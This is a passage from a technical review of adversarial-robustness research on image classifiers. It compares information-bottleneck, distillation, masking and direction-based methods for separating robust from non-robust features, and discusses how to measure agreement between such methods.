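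Jeong and colleagues also swap one image's nuisance code with another's and rebuild the image. With DisenIB, an earlier two-code bottleneck, a swap could change the image completely, so its nuisance code must have contained much of the content. With their own method, the swap mostly preserved the object.

The robustness measure is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, provably no perturbation below a certain L2 size would change the result. With a limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 56.8% of pictures are provably classified correctly, compared with 39.6% for the standard variational bottleneck. These figures don't depend on how strong an attack is used for testing, but the limit is small. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 size more than 17 times as large.

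### Separating measurement noise

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, also use two codes, but to remove measurement noise from small scientific datasets. "Adversarial" refers to two networks trained against each other, and the experiments don't include adversarial perturbations of the input. In their main application, the model predicts the strength of cement from its recipe. It was trained on 60 earlier recipes, with 30% of them used for validation, and tested on nine new ones. It explained 89.7% of the variance in strength, compared with 61.7% for the variational bottleneck, though nine recipes are a very small test.

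The method trains the encoders against a discriminator to keep the task code and the noise code independent, which is the part most relevant to robust and non-robust features. The discriminator receives pairs of codes that either come from the same input or have had their noise codes shuffled among the inputs to break any connection. The encoders learn to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable, which is only possible if the codes are independent. Unlike the KL loss in the three-encoder model, this compares the right distributions for testing independence.

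A useless noise code, such as random numbers unrelated to the input, would easily be independent of the task code. Ning and colleagues therefore require the noise code to help predict the target when combined with the task code. A second stage then searches the noise code for weak but useful features that the first stage missed. Separating robust from non-robust features would need a similar requirement, because an empty non-robust code would also pass every test of whether it copies the robust code.

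The independence condition must be changed for robust and non-robust codes, because both should predict the label and so can't be independent. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each code indicates the right one 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. The codes then agree on 82% of pictures and share 0.32 bits of information, even though neither was computed from the other. Forcing them to be independent would remove information about the label from at least one of them. Shuffling codes only among pictures of the same class could solve this, because the discriminator would then detect only dependence beyond the label.

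### Compression without a second code

These extra codes would be unnecessary if compression removed non-robust features on its own, as Alemi and colleagues' early results suggested. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes a broader claim for a bottleneck that uses the same measure of dependence as IB-RAR and acts on every intermediate layer. It proves that this bottleneck reduces the classifier's sensitivity to adversarial examples, and reports better robustness whether or not training includes such examples.

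Korshunova and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to gradient obfuscation, and their conclusion carries some weight because Alemi is a co-author. A network has obfuscated gradients when they give an attacker little or no help in finding damaging perturbations that do exist. The gradient might be zero, or it might change randomly each time because the network adds noise to its features. PGD then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is.

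Very large class scores are enough to cause this. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a lead of 2 points. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that lead is 0.12, which is large enough for an attack to use. If we multiply all class scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, and so does the smallest perturbation that changes it. But the slope shrinks to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

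Researchers look for gradient obfuscation with a few simple checks.

- An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step.
- An attacker who can compute the network's gradients should do better than one who can't.
- Accuracy should fall to zero, or at most to chance, when the perturbation has no limit.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* reports that its defence passes all three tests. Some of the MNIST networks that Korshunova and colleagues tested failed the last test. For the three-encoder model, Wang, Deng and colleagues show that accuracy falls from 58.4% to 57.8% when the number of PGD steps rises from 10 to 100. Accuracy is about 80% under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, well above that under PGD, as it should be.

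Passing these checks makes obfuscation less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a varied set of strong attacks is still necessary. For example, a variant of the three-encoder model trained on attacks with a different loss scores higher than the main version under PGD (63.3%) but lower under AutoAttack (48.3%).

The clearest result on bottlenecks without adversarial training also comes from AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to test two earlier bottleneck methods, including the one from the 2021 paper, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Both had 0% accuracy under attack, so at the usual perturbation limits, compression alone doesn't remove the features that attacks exploit. The certified results of Jeong and colleagues show an improvement without adversarial training, but for much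 smaller perturbations and with a method meant to keep more predictive information.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Kuang and colleagues found a bottleneck method that does better, reaching 25.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarially training the network itself. They use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher is adversarially trained, so the student gets information about attacks indirectly.

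The student learns from the teacher in two ways. Instead of the true label, its target is the teacher's full list of class probabilities, known as soft labels. It must also match the teacher's intermediate features, and a set of trained weights decides which teacher layer guides which student layer. The loss is

cross-entropy with the soft labels + β · (weighted squared distance between student and teacher features)

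For the second term, which takes the place of compression, Kuang and colleagues start from the variational bound but centre its reference distribution on the teacher's features for the same picture. If the reference distribution and the distribution of the student's features are both Gaussian with variance one, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The term limits only the information about the picture that the student's features carry beyond what the teacher's features carry. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the penalty is zero however much detail the teacher retains, so the term rewards imitation more than compression.

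In the main experiments, the student also trains on adversarial examples. The table shows how changing one part of the method affects results on CIFAR-10. The student is a ResNet-18, which reaches 47.73% accuracy under AutoAttack with ordinary adversarial training.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.17% | 52.11% |
| No feature matching | 83.37% | 51.48% |
| True labels instead of soft labels | 85.25% | 48.35% |
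| Soft labels from a standard network | 86.38% | 43.79% |

Most of the improvement comes from the robust teacher's soft labels. Replacing them with a standard network's soft labels loses 8.3 points and leaves the student less robust than ordinary adversarial training does. Feature matching, which represents the compression term, adds only 0.6 points.

Takahashi and colleagues add a second teacher with standard training, hoping to recover some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. They cite earlier research which found that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and that distillation is an efficient way to transfer it. In their "double distillation", the standard teacher provides the soft labels for clean images, and the robust teacher provides everything else. In "joint distillation", the student also matches the standard teacher's features on clean images.

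Joint distillation raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.25% to 84.02% and barely changes accuracy under AutoAttack, from 51.81% to 51.89%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 1.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 0.25. These differences are small, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Training with the extra teacher also takes about one and a half times as long. For the smallest student, with one million weights, joint distillation lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points, which Takahashi and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity to learn from two very different teachers.

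A standard teacher presumably relies on many non-robust features, so joint distillation trains the student to fit robust and non-robust features into one representation, whereas AAT++ keeps them in separate codes. The joint student is 54.8% accurate under PGD. AAT++'s combined prediction is more accurate on clean images but mostly fails under a similar attack, because the classifier still relies on the non-robust code when an attacker has changed it.

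## Whether different methods find the same split

Noise tuning, trained masks and separate encoders each return a robust part, but not necessarily the same one. If a layer consists of robust and non-robust features, methods with different definitions should divide them in roughly the same way. If they don't, the split may reflect the procedure more than the network.

None of the papers discussed so far compares two methods' splits of the same network, or reports how stable one method's split is across training runs, layers or pictures. Kim and colleagues come closest by counting the robust channels at several values of β, but a count doesn't show whether the same channels stay robust. They also fit one mask to each clean picture and another to its attacked version, so they could have checked how many channels switch between robust and non-robust under attack, but they report only what the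 resulting parts predict.

### Measuring agreement

Two methods can select some of the same channels by chance, so a raw count of shared channels overstates agreement. In a layer of 512 channels, for example, two methods might each call 100 channels robust and share 60 of them. If both had chosen at random, they would share about 20 on average (100 × 100 / 512), with a standard deviation of 3.6, so chance can't explain an overlap of 60. But the methods still disagree about 80 channels, because each calls 40 robust that the other doesn't.

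The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared channels by the number that at least one method calls robust, here 60/140 = 0.43. Cohen's kappa also counts agreement on the non-robust channels and corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of channels on which the methods agree, and p_e is the fraction expected by chance. The methods agree on 60 robust and 372 non-robust channels, so p_o = 432/512 = 0.84. With p_e = 0.69, kappa is about 0.50. Kappa averages 0 for random selections and equals 1 for identical ones.

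| Robust channels, first method | Robust channels, second method | Shared | Shared by chance | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 19.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 400 | 360 | 312.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 19.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The second row shows why the correction matters. The Jaccard overlap nearly doubles because both methods call most channels robust, while kappa hardly moves.

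In the third row, every channel that is robust under the first method is also robust under the second. The two methods could rank all 512 channels identically and still have a kappa of only 0.29 because their thresholds differ. This is a real risk with the noise procedure, whose robust part shrinks as β rises. A fairer comparison would compute a rank correlation between the scores before any threshold, such as tuned noise levels and average mask values, or compare the 100 highest-scoring channels from each method.

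### Fair comparisons

Two methods can't agree closely if either one gives inconsistent results when repeated. The noise procedure uses random noise, so repeating it on the same picture may move some channels across the threshold. If the random errors of two methods are independent, the correlation between their scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations (each method's correlation with its own repeat runs). With self-correlations of 0.6 and 0.9, the limit is 0.73, so a measured correlation of 0.7 would be close to perfect agreement, allowing for random error.

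The methods must also divide the same features. FSR, the trained mask described earlier, changes the network while learning to split its features, so one would have to freeze the network after FSR training and run the noise procedure on its feature map. One would also average FSR's mask over each channel's grid to get one score per channel.

When two networks are trained from different random starting weights, channel 17 in one has no particular connection to channel 17 in the other, so researchers would first have to pair the channels by how similarly they respond to the same pictures. Channels in different layers of one network don't match by number either. Comparing the labels that the robust parts predict would avoid the pairing, but if both masks leak the true label, both parts will predict it almost every time and agree for that reason alone.

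Label leakage can also inflate agreement between masks. The noise procedure appears to favour channels that support the true label, and FSR's training does so explicitly. For a picture of a frog, both methods could therefore pick the channels whose weights in the head favour "frog", without either detecting robustness. Adding a third selection based on those weights alone would help check this. If each method agrees with that selection as closely as it agrees with the other method, the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that they detect robustness.

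### Channels or directions

Low agreement could also mean that channels are the wrong thing to sort. Suppose a layer contains a robust feature r and a non-robust feature n, but stores them in two channels as

a = (r + n)/√2  and  b = (r − n)/√2

A mask can keep a, keep b, keep both or keep neither. Either channel alone contains r and n in equal amounts, so no mask isolates r. The sum of the channels does, because the two n terms cancel:

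a + b = √2 · r

A *direction* in feature space is a weighted sum of channels like this one. Each channel is also a direction, with all the weight on that channel.

Even sorting every channel correctly can miss a robust feature. Let r and n each have a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and let an attacker shift r by up to 0.06 and n by up to 3. Under attack, the usefulness of r falls to 0.74 and that of n to −2.2. Channel a has a usefulness of 1.13, which the attack lowers to −1.03, so it is non-robust. (Scaling a to variance one would change these numbers but not their signs.) Channel b has no correlation with the label, because the contributions of r and n cancel. Neither channel is therefore robust, although the layer fully contains the robust feature r.

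Tuning the noise does not help either, because at any setting it adds the same amount of noise to the robust feature r and the non-robust feature n. If the procedure adds independent noise with standard deviations s_a and s_b to the two channels, the noise that reaches each feature has variance (s_a² + s_b²)/2.

In a purely linear network, aligning features with individual channels would have no advantage over spreading them across channels, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the features. Rectification acts on each channel separately, so it can favour alignment during training. How closely features align with channels in real networks has to be measured.

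### Fragile components inside each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that fragility sits inside almost every neuron instead of in a separate group of them. They study pictures built from a dictionary of d patterns, each picture containing only about k of them, and a label that depends on which patterns are present and with what sign. They prove that a two-layer network with standard training learns neurons with weights of roughly this form:

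w ≈ M_j + Σ over other patterns j′ of c_j′ · M_j′

M_j, a single pattern, is a robust feature. The rest is a "dense mixture" of traces of all the other patterns, with coefficients c_j′ of order k/d.

The mixture barely affects clean pictures, because each picture contains few patterns and their traces are tiny. An attacker can instead add a little of every pattern at once, so that all the traces add up. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, the mixture's response to an ordinary picture of length 1 is about 0.003, and its response to a perturbation of the same length along the mixture is about 0.28, a hundred times as much. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

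Standard training adds the mixture because gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, including the sum of all patterns. The training objective does not penalize the mixture, so it stays. In this setting, the network's clean accuracy is almost perfect and its accuracy under attack is near zero, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixture while changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that it mostly purifies existing features, without learning new robust features or discarding non-robust ones.

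If each neuron combines a robust pattern with a fragile mixture, a mask over neurons can't separate the two, because it keeps or removes them together.

The proof covers only two-layer networks and this artificial kind of data, so Allen-Zhu and Li also measured weights in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two deeper image networks, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, using the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. If their principle holds, this value should be high for most neurons (such as 0.8 or more) and low between different neurons (such as 0.2 or less). They report that the measurements fit this pattern. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a fairly large change, because the part of the new weights perpendicular to the old ones then makes up 36% of the new weights' squared length.

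They also tested single layers of ResNet-34. They trained the network adversarially, froze the layers below a chosen one, then reset the remaining layers to random weights and retrained them without attacks. Although the retrained layers received features from a robust network, accuracy under attack was 0%, so a split at one layer can't capture fragility that later layers add.

In the last stage, they trained the later layers adversarially and stopped once accuracy matched the original network's, because two neurons can swap places if training continues too long. Such swaps would also make a stable split look unstable to anyone comparing channels by index.

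### Entangled patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* makes a related claim about patterns in images. A non-robust feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the object, or to a small but predictive part of a larger, recognisable pattern, such as the whiskers of a cat. In the second case, the paper calls the robust and non-robust features entangled.

To test for entanglement, the researchers trained a classifier on non-robust features only and tested it on pictures in which, ideally, only robust features are useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifier should do no better than chance. The researchers made the training pictures with Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling method. They made the test pictures, like the robust dataset described earlier, by copying an adversarially trained network's activations. The table gives accuracies on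 test pictures made with networks trained against L2 attacks of different sizes.

| Dataset (accuracy from guessing) | Target class in training | Attack size ¼ | Attack size ½ | Attack size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | random | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | set by a fixed rule | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9 (11.1%) | random | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9 (11.1%) | set by a fixed rule | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

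The fixed rule is again the stricter test, because under it robust features can only lower the score. On ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine broad classes, accuracy is still about twice chance. On CIFAR-10 it is only three or four percentage points above chance, so the evidence there is much weaker.

The test pictures may not be as free of non-robust features as the argument requires. An adversarially trained network still makes many mistakes under attack, so its activations presumably depend on some non-robust features, and copying those activations would copy those features too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 pictures made in a similar way reached only 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. Some of the apparent entanglement could therefore come from non-robust features left in the test pictures.

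The paper also reports that adversarial examples made on a robust classifier fool other networks more often than examples made on a standard one. This would be surprising if fragile and robust features were entirely separate, because attacks made on a classifier that ignores fragile features should be poor at exploiting those features in other networks.

### Superposition

Entanglement is harder to undo when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. For example, a layer with two channels might store three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, along directions 120° apart. Reading the layer along the first direction gives x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. No other direction isolates x₁ either, because it would have to be perpendicular to the directions of both x₂ and x₃, which is impossible in a plane. If x₁ is robust and the others are not, even a split by directions fails.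 A nonlinear operation such as a threshold can still recover x₁ when the features are rarely active together.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines what happens to the features when it does. Its model compresses 100 input features, x, into 20 dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error, either on clean inputs alone or on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01.

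In his main experiment, he decides in advance which features are robust. He multiplies 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that an attack can easily overwhelm the 70. He tests four levels of sparsity, with each feature active in 10% to 22% of inputs depending on the level. The adversarially trained model drops exactly the 70 small features at all four levels, while the standard model drops none at the two sparsest.

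The two groups seem to be split perfectly by robustness, and they also differ greatly in size. The 70 small features together make up only 0.26% of the average squared length of an input, so a model that ignores them loses almost nothing. Adversarial training may drop them because they are fragile or because the model loses least by ignoring them. Separating these explanations would require large features that an attacker can easily change, or small ones that the attacker can't change.

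An earlier experiment in the same paper also complicates the explanation. There, all 100 features have the same distribution, so none is more robust than another in the data. The adversarially trained models still drop more features than the standard ones. Whatever makes the dropped features costly in that case must come from how the model arranges them. Elimadi reports that they interfere more with the others, whereas the retained features tend to lie in opposite pairs. (The printed formula for interference, WWᵀ, compares the 20 dimensions; comparing the 100 features would need WᵀW.)

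He chose the four settings because adversarial training consistently drops more features in that range. He describes the model as an approximation because it reconstructs inputs instead of predicting labels. The model therefore has no direct counterpart to "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

Elimadi's result seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who say that adversarial training purifies features without removing them. But the two models have different sources of fragility. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the patterns are all about equally important to the label, and the weakness comes from mixing them. In Elimadi's model, particular features are weak by construction, so removing them is the obvious fix. Masks suit this second kind of fragility only if each feature has its own channel, which is impossible with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the layer wider may not be enough, since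 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* found low robustness at every bottleneck width.

### Correcting features instead of selecting them

In their later paper on causal features, Kim and colleagues use correction instead of selection. They borrow the instrumental variable, a tool economists use when they can't run an experiment. For example, people with more education earn more, but ability might raise both. David Card therefore looked at how close people had lived to a college, which affects education but presumably doesn't affect earnings in any other way. He could then use the differences in education that came from proximity to estimate the effect of education on earnings.

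Kim and colleagues use as their instrument the change that an attack causes in a layer's features:

Z = f_l(X + δ) − f_l(X)

Two small convolutional networks then play against each other. The first, g, turns Z into a more damaging change, g(Z). The second, h, receives g(Z) and computes a correction, which the method adds to the clean features in place of the damage. Let p_g be the probability that the head gives to the true label with the damage, and p_h the probability with the correction. Then g tries to raise, and h to lower, the average of

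(−log p_h) · (−log p_g)

A penalty on the squared difference between the averages of Z and g(Z) keeps g close to what real attacks do. If p_g is 0.1 and p_h is 0.9, the product of their natural logarithms is 0.24. Lowering p_g to 0.01 doubles the product, and h can reduce it only by raising p_h. The published formula gives this product the opposite sign, which would reward h for wrong predictions.

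The robust part here is the corrected feature map, from which the head should predict the true label even after the worst change g can find. Unlike tolerance of random noise, this definition refers to attacks directly. But the method produces new activation values, not a list of robust channels that could be compared with the earlier split by kappa.

The choice of instrument is also questionable. Proximity to a college would be a poor instrument if ambitious families moved closer to colleges, because ability would then influence it. An attack depends on the picture, its true label and the network's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues list non-robust features among the possible hidden influences, and it is hard to see how Z, which comes from the attack, could be independent of them. Z may also reveal the true class to h, because the attack pushes features away from that class. An accurate prediction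 from the corrected features would then partly reflect label leakage.

Z would still be useful for checking the noise-based split. Its absolute value, averaged over a channel's grid and over many pictures, measures how far attacks move that channel. If the noise procedure finds robust channels, its noise levels should be high for channels that attacks move little relative to their spread. Kim and colleagues compute both quantities, in separate papers, so the comparison would need no new method.

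### Ranking directions by robustness

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, measure usefulness and robustness along directions. They study linear classifiers on Gaussian data with two classes. An attack matrix Σ describes how far an attacker can push the data along each direction. Leaving out a scaling factor, the robustness of a direction θ is

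E[ y·θᵀx ] − ε·√(θᵀΣθ)

Like Goh's rule for weighted sums of pixel values, this subtracts a sensitivity term from usefulness. A direction counts as robust if the result is positive. Of the definitions used to make a split, this is the closest to Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because it includes both the label and the worst allowed perturbation.

Tanner and colleagues group directions into blocks with the same variance, importance to the label and exposure to attack. They find that protecting some directions during training reduces clean accuracy, while others can be protected without a loss. This result requires more than one block, because when all directions belong to a single block, every kind of adversarial training performs equally well once there is enough data.

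An attacker on a deep network changes the picture, not the features directly, but a similar formula works for small perturbations. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's features with respect to the pixels. A perturbation δ changes the features by about Jδ, so an attacker with an L2 limit of ε can shift the features along a direction u by up to about ε·‖Jᵀu‖. Subtracting the average of this shift over pictures from each direction's usefulness would give a ranking of directions. This ranking could find r in the example with channels a and b, which no ranking of the two channels can do.

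A ranking of directions is also ambiguous, because there are infinitely many directions. On a plot with r and n as perpendicular axes, the attacker from that example leaves a positive correlation along every direction within about 19° of r on one side and 11° on the other. Two methods could therefore choose different directions within this range and both be right. Channels a and b, at 45°, lie outside it.

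One can still compare the spaces that the chosen directions span. If P and Q are the matrices that project onto the robust spaces of two methods, the sum of the diagonal entries of PQ measures their overlap. When both spaces consist of whole channels, this sum is the number of shared channels, which is 60 in the first example. Two random 100-dimensional spaces in 512 dimensions have an average overlap of 100 × 100 / 512, again about 20. The same correction for chance therefore applies, so one scale could cover both masks and directions.

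### Usefulness under other kinds of learning

Even if two methods agreed on which features of a classifier are non-robust, those features might be useful only to classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this with three kinds of label-free learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

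The researchers made robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure with a supervised classifier as the filter. They trained networks on each version in all four ways, added a linear classifier on top and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of learning achieves on the original data. This ratio is the relative usefulness, and a feature's overall score is its lowest ratio.

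On CIFAR-10, the robust version scores 0.79 overall and the non-robust version 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust version keeps 0.88 of the original accuracy under supervised learning and 0.86 with a diffusion model, while the non-robust version keeps 0.65 under supervised learning but only 0.14 with a diffusion model. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning.

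Attacks show a similar pattern. Adversarial examples made on one supervised network usually fool supervised networks with other architectures, but they transfer poorly to networks trained in another way, even when the architecture is the same.

These results limit Ilyas and colleagues' claim but don't refute it. Their definition concerns the correlation between a feature and the label, which is a property of the data and doesn't depend on how a model is trained. The supervised score of 0.65 confirms that a classifier can use such features. The low scores for other kinds of learning may mean only that those methods don't pick up faint patterns. A network that fills in missing pixels, for example, gains little from reproducing a pattern too weak to see, just as Elimadi's model loses little by dropping its small features. Strengthening the non-robust patterns before training would help test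 this, but they might then no longer count as non-robust.

Networks trained without attacks on a robust version of CIFAR-10 were not very robust. Under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 4/255, they scored 3.5% with supervised learning and 0.2% with the worst of the four kinds of learning. The researchers note that results depend heavily on how one varies the pictures during training, and suggest that the data alone may not be the source of the weakness. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with frozen layers also suggests this, since standard training produced a fragile network even on top of robust features.
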